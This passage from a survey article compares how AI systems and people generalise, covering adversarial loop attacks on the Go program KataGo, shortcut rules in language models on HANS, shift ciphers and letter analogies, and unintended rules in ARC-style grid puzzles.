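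The novice's victory is weaker evidence than Pelrine's wins. Human beginners make many defensive moves whether or not they need them, so a beginner can save a group without noticing that it was in danger. An early KataGo network also made many such moves, and sometimes escaped a forerunner of the loop attack as a result. Pelrine had to judge when a loop was in danger in order to capture it.

### Attempts to repair the program

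David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with loops. This stopped the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents that beat the repaired program.

They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch on its own games. The transformer version won two of three games against professionals.

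| Defended program | What the defence stopped | What still beat it | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original loop attack | New loop attack | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original loop attack | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Both attacks above, almost completely | Attack with a larger loop | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Original attack and those from earlier rounds, in most games | Loop attack from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
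| Vision transformer | No specific attack | Adapted loop attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which does not use a loop. KataGo plays a move that lets the opponent capture two stones, then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The opponent uses the delay to rescue a large group. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it has the information it needs to avoid the mistake.

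The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers without using the programs from the earlier rounds. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. However, the defence seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both programs had 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games.

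The loop attacks differed in the loop's size and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues think a person who could beat one version could almost certainly beat them all. The defended programs learned to beat the versions they had trained on but lost to new ones. This suggests that training taught them partial rules for particular kinds of loop rather than a systematic way to judge all loops.

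Tseng and colleagues tested no network newer than May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions of KataGo still have the weakness. Researchers still use KataGo to measure features of Go positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) calculates the tension in a position from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point on the board. The measure stayed stable when the researchers varied the search depth, but that check can't detect an error that KataGo makes at every depth. The loop error probably matters little for ordinary games, but it would matter more in a study of unusual positions.

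### What is known about the cause

Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, a method that passes liberty counts from stone to stone could count the same liberties twice when the group forms a loop, because the counts would travel all the way around it. No experiment has shown that KataGo's network does this.

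The vision transformer tested Wu's idea, since attention can link distant points on the board directly. It also lost to loops, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. The result does show that a network can have the weakness without convolution. But a transformer could also learn a local method, so the rest of Wu's suggestion may still be right.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed loop and one with the loop broken by a small change. A few parts of layer 26, out of about 40 layers, responded very differently to the two, while earlier layers did not. The repaired KataGo differed from the original in much the same parts. These parts may therefore be involved in the error, but the comparison does not show what they compute. A stronger test would be to edit them and see whether KataGo's judgement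 changes, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's internal board. There seems to be no fuller mechanistic analysis of the weakness yet.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a flawed way of judging groups, because its opponent never exploits the flaw. *Beyond the Board* also mentions the strategic dynamics of Go as a possible cause. In the vision transformer, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the program got stronger, which fits the self-play explanation but does not prove it. Comparing it with an equally strong program trained another way would be more informative. A shortage of loops in the training games cannot be the whole explanation, because the defended programs trained on many loops and still failed on new ones.

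Whatever the cause, KataGo judges groups by a shortcut that works in the kinds of games it plays against itself but fails on groups that form loops, where counting liberties would still work.

### Does every fixed player have such a weakness?

Perfect play in Go is out of reach, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so any player who never changes must have weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. KataGo could not learn between games, while its opponent practised against it about a million times and could consult KataGo's network. Nobody can test a professional this way, but if someone could, they would probably find a winning strategy. KataGo's losses alone therefore do not show that it judges positions differently from people.

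The kind of mistake a program makes is better evidence. Tseng and colleagues define a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over during a game and consistently and deliberately get a much better result. An observer who knows how the game will go picks the moments to take over, but the person doesn't know what comes next. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the loop. A weakness that KataGo shared with amateurs would not count against it.

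The result shows that KataGo and people fail in different positions, so they generalise differently. It does not show that people are harder to exploit overall, because this standard counts only mistakes that people would avoid, and KataGo could also take over from a professional at many points in a game and do better.

The failed repairs support this conclusion, but the comparison with human learning is uneven because someone can explain the danger to a novice in a sentence or two, whereas KataGo had to learn it from examples. A fairer test would be to show people a few lost games without explanation and see whether they could then defend against a new kind of loop.

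## Language tasks: word overlap, probable answers and altered alphabets

A trained opponent revealed KataGo's misjudgement of loops by steering games towards them. Researchers who study language models more often start by guessing what rule a model has learned, then write sentences, coded messages or puzzles for which that rule and the intended one give different answers.

### Does one sentence follow from another?

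In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, must be true if another, the premise, is true. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. But the word-matching rule would also wrongly accept that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

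*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models for this lexical overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence rule accepts a hypothesis that appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. The constituent rule accepts such a run only if it is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

| Rule | Pair for which the rule is right | Pair for which the rule is wrong |
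|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

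Training on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, does little to penalise these rules. Of its 392,702 pairs, 2,419 have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, and in 89 per cent of those the hypothesis follows from the premise. A model that always judged such hypotheses to follow would be wrong on 261 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand of the full set. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a model could handle them by learning another crude rule, about negation.

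McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The three rules give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN also receives the grammatical structure of each sentence. BERT, one of the best models of the time, is a transformer that had already learned from a large body of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

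| Model | MNLI test | Overlap right | Subsequence right | Constituent right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT accepted nearly every hypothesis in HANS, as a model that followed the rules would. It was therefore not guessing, although its average score of about 55 per cent was close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

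BERT made some exceptions, correctly rejecting about half of the pairs in which the hypothesis came from a clause after a word such as "if" or "unless". But it rejected none of the pairs in which the hypothesis merely swapped the subject and the object, as with the doctors and the lawyer. Earlier research had found that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed here but did not use it.

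People found HANS fairly hard too, but their errors followed a different pattern. The 95 online participants averaged 76 per cent correct, with 75 per cent on pairs where the hypothesis followed and 77 per cent on pairs where it did not. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The researchers had excluded another 105 participants who failed simple control questions. This may have left only unusually careful readers, but it probably doesn't explain why the errors were so evenly spread. Someone who relied on word overlap could have passed the controls, which used either two identical sentences or a hypothesis with "did not" added.

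People do sometimes make a similar mistake. In an older experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

The failure was easy to fix on HANS itself. The researchers added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, about 8 per cent of the size of MNLI. BERT then scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. To test whether it had learned something more general, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT did well on several of the missing templates, but not on passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies that the tourists supported the authors. Its accuracy on these fell from 100 per cent before the extra training to zero after it. The extra pairs still included many passives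 whose hypothesis did not follow, so BERT had probably learned to reject passives in general, which is another shortcut. KataGo's developers had a similar problem when they trained it against particular kinds of loop.

The HANS scores come from four models, dating from 2019 or earlier, that learned the task from MNLI. People now usually put such questions to a language model directly, without training it on a set like MNLI, so the scores don't show whether a current model uses any of the three rules. A high score on the original sentences wouldn't rule this out, because the sentences are public and a newer model may have seen them in training. A retest would need new templates, and separate scores for pairs where each rule is right and pairs where it is wrong.

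### Decoding a message by guessing what it says

MNLI's shortage of counterexamples affected one task, but language models also share a much broader training task, predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this training would affect performance even on tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) They expected models to be more accurate when the task is common and when the input and the answer are probable as ordinary text.

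Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide the answers to puzzles, and readers decode them by moving each letter back 13 places. In one test, the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The last word of the coded message was "bjy", in which b goes back to o, j to w and y to l. GPT-4 decoded it as "own", which would have been "bja" in the cipher.

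Bayes' rule shows why a model might do this:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right is the probability of the coded message if the answer is correct, and the second is the probability of the answer as ordinary text. Because "own" can never produce "bjy", its first term is zero for an exact decoder, and the second term makes no difference.

Now suppose, using invented numbers, that a slightly unreliable decoder gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" after "a bridge of their". The score for "owl" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the score for "own" is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the decoder outputs "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

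To vary the probability of a text, they started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to make less likely sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled most of the words to make very unlikely ones. To vary the probability of the task, they compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of these tests.

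| What varied | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Decode a shift of 1, or a shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
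| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |

The probability of the input generally mattered less than that of the answer. The most striking differences were between shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in internet text, but fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. Difficulty does not explain the gap, since a shift of 2 is surely no harder than a shift of 3.

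Another comparison supports the frequency explanation. Ascending and descending order for numbers appear about equally often in internet text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82 and 80 per cent). The problem was also not that the models receive words or pieces of words instead of letters, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words.

GPT-4's errors also fit the Bayesian account, in which a decoder that gets almost no information from the message has to rely on what is probable as text. GPT-4's wrong answers tended to stay close to the right one with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 10 it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message, including Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

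The evidence for a contrast with people is weaker here than in the HANS study, because it rests on an expectation about how people would behave. McCoy and colleagues reason that someone who can decode a message with a shift of 13 probably knows the procedure and could use it with any shift and any words. That seems right for a person with a pencil, a written alphabet and plenty of time. But a person decoding in a hurry might also write "own" for "owl", and would probably find it harder to sort words in reverse alphabetical order. People may therefore differ from GPT-4 more in the size of the effect than in whether they show it. A fair comparison would give people the same messages and vary their time limit.

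### The same tests on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tests to o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released that year.

Task frequency now had a much smaller effect. The preview joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters. The researchers suspected that the tasks were now too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. They used only words beginning with the letter i in the sorting task, and less probable sentences as the messages in the decoding task. The preview then did better on the common version of each task than on the rare one.

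The effect of answer probability remained large. On the shift cipher, the preview was right 92 per cent of the time for the most probable answers and 47 per cent for the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but its gap was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

The preview used far more tokens in its chain of thought to join second letters than first letters, although it was almost always right in both cases. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Equal accuracy on two versions of a task therefore does not show that they were equally easy for a reasoning model.

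OpenAI did not publish the chains of thought, so the researchers could only suggest causes. The model might favour probable text while writing each step, or it might favour chains that lead to a more probable answer. One remedy they propose is to add components that do not depend on probability, such as a program that runs Python code. A model that wrote a correct decoding program and copied out its result would not have to guess between "owl" and "own". In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the journal version of the original study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues therefore limit their claims to models that work on text alone. They also claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models cannot do them.

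### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) also tested whether models can reason about something new, using rare versions of familiar tasks that it calls counterfactual tasks. In one, models had to work out what Python code would do if Python numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of these tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions, so at least part of their ability seemed to depend on the familiar conditions.

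The longest dispute over such tests concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple way to study how people make analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, although there is no single right answer.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023). GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that the model seemed to have acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on these problems.

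Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data, and tested the model with a shuffled alphabet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger comparison. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the altered alphabet with each problem.

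Suppose b and u have swapped places in the alphabet, so that b comes after t. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b. A solver that ignored the new alphabet would answer q r s u. But i j k l changes to i j k m in both alphabets, so when only a few letters have moved, you can't tell from some problems which alphabet a solver used.

Lewis and Mitchell tested three GPT models and 263 people recruited online, each of whom solved 14 problems. Some problems also required generalising, for example from letters to numbers or from a short string to a longer one. The table gives the average accuracy across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

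| Solver | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

The problems with two or three generalisations did not include symbols, and neither did GPT-3's problems with one.

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. On harder problems that required one generalisation, people also did much worse with symbols, and with three generalisations, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet. So the evidence that people cope better with an unfamiliar alphabet comes mainly from the simplest problems.

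### Does counting explain the failures?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argue that a solver has to work out each letter's position to use an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models are known to count badly. A model might therefore understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter. Firestone recommends distinguishing competence from performance in this way, and Webb and colleagues tested the distinction by removing the suspected obstacle.

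Webb and colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Some problems involved a change to the next letter of the alphabet, and others a jump of two letters. Without code, GPT-4 did clearly worse than about 200 human participants, but with code its overall accuracy was not significantly different from theirs. The listed errors imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 next-letter problems and 30 of 60 problems with a jump of two.

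GPT-4 usually ran code to find the positions of the letters without being told to. It got nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by a jump of two wrong, apparently because it used a jump of one instead of measuring the jump with code. It did just as well with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers made up, so it could not have been repeating published answers.

Many of GPT-4's other errors followed a reasonable rule that the designers had not intended. One alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w and later contains the run j, r, q, a, h. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters, so h r q a j should become j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and it gives h a q r j. Such alternatives accounted for 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors, and Webb and colleagues put the figure for people at 39 per cent, using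 Lewis and Mitchell's data. The similar percentages suggest that some of these wrong answers came from ambiguous puzzles rather than a failure to reason.

The reply is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could solve only problems like those in its training data, but weaker evidence that counting caused the failures. Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually also wrote out its reasoning, so either the code or the written reasoning could have produced the improvement. Testing a version that wrote out its reasoning but had no code would have separated the two effects.

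Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet. The simplest problems often require little more than that, so difficulty with counting is unlikely to fully explain the models' errors on them.

Counting explains even less about Lewis and Mitchell's other tests. In one, solvers had to find the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 was right 81 per cent of the time on the original problems, where the gap was always at the bottom right, and people were right 72 per cent of the time. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48 per cent while people scored 77 per cent. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions on a simple example, so it had understood the format. One possible reason is that a gap at the end makes the answer the natural next item in the text, which is what a language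 model learns to predict. (Puzzles that use coloured grids raise further questions about unintended rules.)

Webb and colleagues accept that people do not solve these problems by writing code to find letters in a list. As with a model that uses a calculator, the score with code measures the model and its tool together, and it is not evidence that the model makes analogies the way people do.

Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models and written reasoning steps for later work, so their scores describe older models answering immediately. The o1 preview, the newest model in any of these studies, did well on rare versions of simple tasks. This suggests that a reasoning model would lose less from a shuffled alphabet, but none of the studies tested that. The effect of answer probability persisted in the o1 preview after one round of training for reasoning, but the studies don't show whether it persists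 in the models of 2026.

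## Abstract grid puzzles: correct answers from unintended rules

Some of GPT-4's wrong answers to letter-string analogies followed a reasonable rule that the designers had not intended. Unintended rules can also produce right answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues looked for such cases in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) by asking reasoning models to state the rule behind each answer.

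Their puzzles belong to a family that François Chollet started in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also known as ARC-AGI-1). An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every square is right. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as basic ideas of objects, numbers and geometry, so that scores would measure humanlike general intelligence.

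ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles from 2023, covers 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". It has ten puzzles for each idea and three test grids for each puzzle, which makes 480 tasks.

### A rule about colour codes

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured squares and must give the colour of the middle one. Researchers usually give such grids to language models as text, with a code number from 0 to 9 for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out a different rule: of the colours that occur least often, choose the one with the second-smallest code number, or the only one if there is just one. The table applies both rules to some invented rows.

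| Row | Use | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 | Example | 5 | 5 |
| 3 3 8 3 3 | Example | 8 | 8 |
| 1 4 6 | Test | 4 | 4 |
| 4 9 6 | Another test | 9 | 6 |

The two rules agree on both examples and on the first test, so a right answer there would not show which one a solver had used. They differ on the last row. Someone looking at a picture of that row would see yellow, brown and magenta squares and have no reason to place magenta between the other two. The numbers that stand for the colors are arbitrary labels, but their order happens to fit the examples.

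In the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but other rules of this kind gave wrong answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code and remove the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

### How often right answers came with unintended rules

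Beger and colleagues gave the 480 tasks to Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3. The models had to return a rule and a grid together. The human answers came from the original ConceptARC study, in which online participants saw the grids as pictures, drew their answers and described their rules.

With text input and a medium amount of reasoning, o3 got 77.1 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people, 66.0 per cent for Gemini and 60.2 per cent for Claude. Claude would have scored 72.5 per cent if the researchers had also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, so a good part of its shortfall came from formatting rather than reasoning.

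In the main analysis of rules, the models could also run Python code. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups: intended, unintended (fits the examples but misses the intended idea) and incorrect (does not fit the examples). The last four columns divide each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
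| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The rule was unintended or incorrect for a little over 27 per cent of o3's and Gemini's correct answers, about 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's.

Errors were also more common when o3 stated an unintended rule. The researchers' percentages for right and wrong grids imply that o3 got the grid right on about 96 per cent of tasks when it stated the intended rule, but on only 55 per cent when it stated an unintended one. Part of this gap may arise because hard puzzles lead to both odd rules and mistakes. But we would also expect a gap if many of the unintended rules were shortcuts that fitted the examples and failed on the test grid.

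Some of these rules did not involve colour codes. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. In another puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top and a line down the right-hand side, so o3 could be right about half the time without knowing what decided between them. In their rules, the models also referred to cells, rows and values more often than people did, and to objects and shapes less often.

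### How secure is the comparison with people?

The true gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than 7 against 27 per cent, because some of the human rules could not be classified. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human share would rise to 26 per cent. That is unlikely, since many were unclear or missing, and 91 per cent of the classified rules were intended. The original study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule overall.

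People can settle on the wrong rule too. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and found that five or more people often submitted the same wrong grid. Researchers could check whether models produce the same grids, and so compare people's and models' mistakes without relying on anyone's description of a rule.

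The format also differed, since people saw colours and the models saw numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given number grids would also start sorting the numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models rested on scores from this same text format, so the unintended rules undermine those claims whatever people would do with numbers. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether people and models reason differently. When o3 received pictures, 30 per cent of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the number format can't be the whole explanation, although some of those rules may have come from misreading the picture.

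Classifying the rules required judgement. When four raters independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on 84.8 per cent on average. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, was 0.70. The classifications are therefore reliable enough to support a difference as large as that between 7 and 27 per cent, but not small differences between models.

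The rule a model states on one attempt is also weak evidence of what it usually does. The researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, without tools. The overall share of rules in each group barely changed, but each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. Claude might well have stated the intended rule for the row of squares on another attempt.

### Is the stated rule the rule the model used?

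A model's stated rule needs checking, because Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 when its internal computation had worked differently. Beger and colleagues compared each model's stated rules with the grids it produced. For text input, the two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This comparison excludes stated rules unrelated to the answer, but it can't show which of two rules a model used when both produce the same grid, as in the first three rows of the table above.

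In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tested model behaviour directly by replacing the ten code numbers with symbols such as ! and ?. This removes the numerical order but leaves every puzzle otherwise the same. On ARC-AGI-1, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77.2 and 80.8 per cent in two runs to 63.2 and 67.1 per cent. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 to about 15 per cent.

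This shows that the score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of format. GPT-5.2 may have been sorting colours by number, or it may simply have had more practice with grids written in digits. A better control would keep the digits but shuffle which digit stands for which colour. Practice with digits would still help, but a rule that relied on the usual order would often stop fitting the examples.

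### The reverse result with images

When given the puzzles as images, the models often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. The figures below for text input are derived from the researchers' breakdown of right and wrong answers, and all come from models that could run Python.

| Model | Input | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
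| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Using accuracy to measure how often o3 found the intended rule would overestimate it by 18 percentage points with text and underestimate it by 11 with images. Accuracy would also rank the models wrongly. With text, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3, but its accuracy was 20 points lower.

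When the puzzles were given as images, the models mostly had trouble seeing and drawing the grids. They often misjudged the grid's size or put objects slightly out of place, and the researchers found such visual errors in 49 per cent of o3's answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. When o3 could run code, it used image-processing software to read the picture, and its accuracy rose from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent. Performance here understates competence, because a model that can describe the transformation but can't count the squares has found the abstraction the puzzle was meant to test.

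### Ten tests of the same rule

When a puzzle has only one test grid, an unintended rule has a good chance of producing the correct answer by luck. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation such as recolouring or moving them. The program was used to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks with three examples and ten test inputs each. None of these tasks could have been in a model's training data, whereas the original ConceptARC puzzles might have been.

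Qwen3.5-27B, the best of eight openly available reasoning models, got an average of 63.48 per cent of the ten test inputs in each task right. It solved at least one input on 93.21 per cent of tasks, but all ten on only 23.17 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models often fail to apply a rule consistently.

Getting ten out of ten is hard for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, so the figure needs a baseline. If Qwen had the same chance of success on every input and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right on

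0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

or about 1 per cent of tasks, and at least one right on practically all of them. If it had either found a rule that worked every time or failed completely, it would have got all ten right on 63 per cent of tasks and none right on the other 37 per cent. The real figures are 23 and 7 per cent, with mixed results on the remaining 70 per cent. Qwen was therefore far more consistent than independent errors would predict, and far less consistent than a solver that either has the rule or doesn't.

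Mixed results can come from a partial rule that covers only some of the inputs, or from mistakes in applying the right one. A solver that always had the right rule but miscopied one grid in ten would get all ten inputs right on only 35 per cent of tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks would also explain the pattern. Suppose each task has its own success rate, errors within a task are independent, and the success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.95 and 0.55, so that many tasks are very easy and some very hard. Qwen would then solve all ten inputs on about 23 per cent of tasks and at least one on about 94 per cent, close to the real figures. So the counts alone can't show that Qwen used partial rules. Researchers would have to check whether the inputs it failed on had something in common.

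Another experiment gives clearer evidence of partial rules, though in a much smaller network. Mondorf and colleagues trained an 18-million-weight transformer from scratch on the three examples from each task, and it solved all ten test inputs on 2 per cent of tasks. With 24 examples per task, it did so on 58.3 per cent. The extra examples presumably ruled out many rules that had fitted the first three. The higher score doesn't mean the small network reasons better than Qwen, which had only three examples of each task and no training on the set.

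### Grouped by operation more than by concept

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen represents the puzzles internally. They recorded its activations just after it read the third example, then compared tasks in groups of three, two with the same label and one with a different label. If the labels were unrelated to the representations, a task would be closer to its match than to the third task half the time.

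In a middle layer of the network, tasks with the same operation were closer 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for tasks with the same ConceptARC concept. The network therefore groups a recolouring task about "inside and outside" more strongly with other recolouring tasks than with other tasks about "inside and outside", although it reflects both operation and concept. Visual resemblance explains little of this, since the figure for operations was still 71.6 per cent when the researchers compared only tasks with similar-looking grids.

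The operation is part of the intended rule in every task, so this result is not evidence of a non-human rule. People might well group all the recolouring puzzles together, but none of this work measured how they would sort the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational, because they did not change the representations to see whether the answers changed.

### Using one rule in five ways

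Someone who understands a puzzle should be able to do more than complete one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested models on five uses of each rule in the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair that did, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

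GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary test grids right. These three and two other models passed all five new tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles. Gemini and Claude scored about the same on the ordinary test, but Gemini's score for passing all five new tests was 20.6 percentage points higher.

Some of the drop again occurs simply because a model has to pass five tests instead of one. Beger and colleagues calculated the score each model would get if its failures were independent, and every model beat that score by 7 to 18 points on these puzzles. They also compared five different tests with five repeats of a single test, using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and the repeats did so in 20.2 per cent. Most of the failures on these puzzles would therefore have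 shown up from repeating a single test.

The study also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another of the tests wrong, its answer agreed with the program 21.1 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected, because an answer that breaks the intended rule will usually conflict with a program that follows it. The figure is mainly useful for ruling out the explanation that the model was consistently applying some other rule that also fitted the examples. Every test began in a new conversation, so the model could not look at its program and had to infer the rule again.

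The researchers expect someone who has understood a rule to pass all five tests, but they did not give the tests to people. Their expectation seems reasonable for judging or repairing a pair of grids, but few people could write the program.

### The scores in 2026

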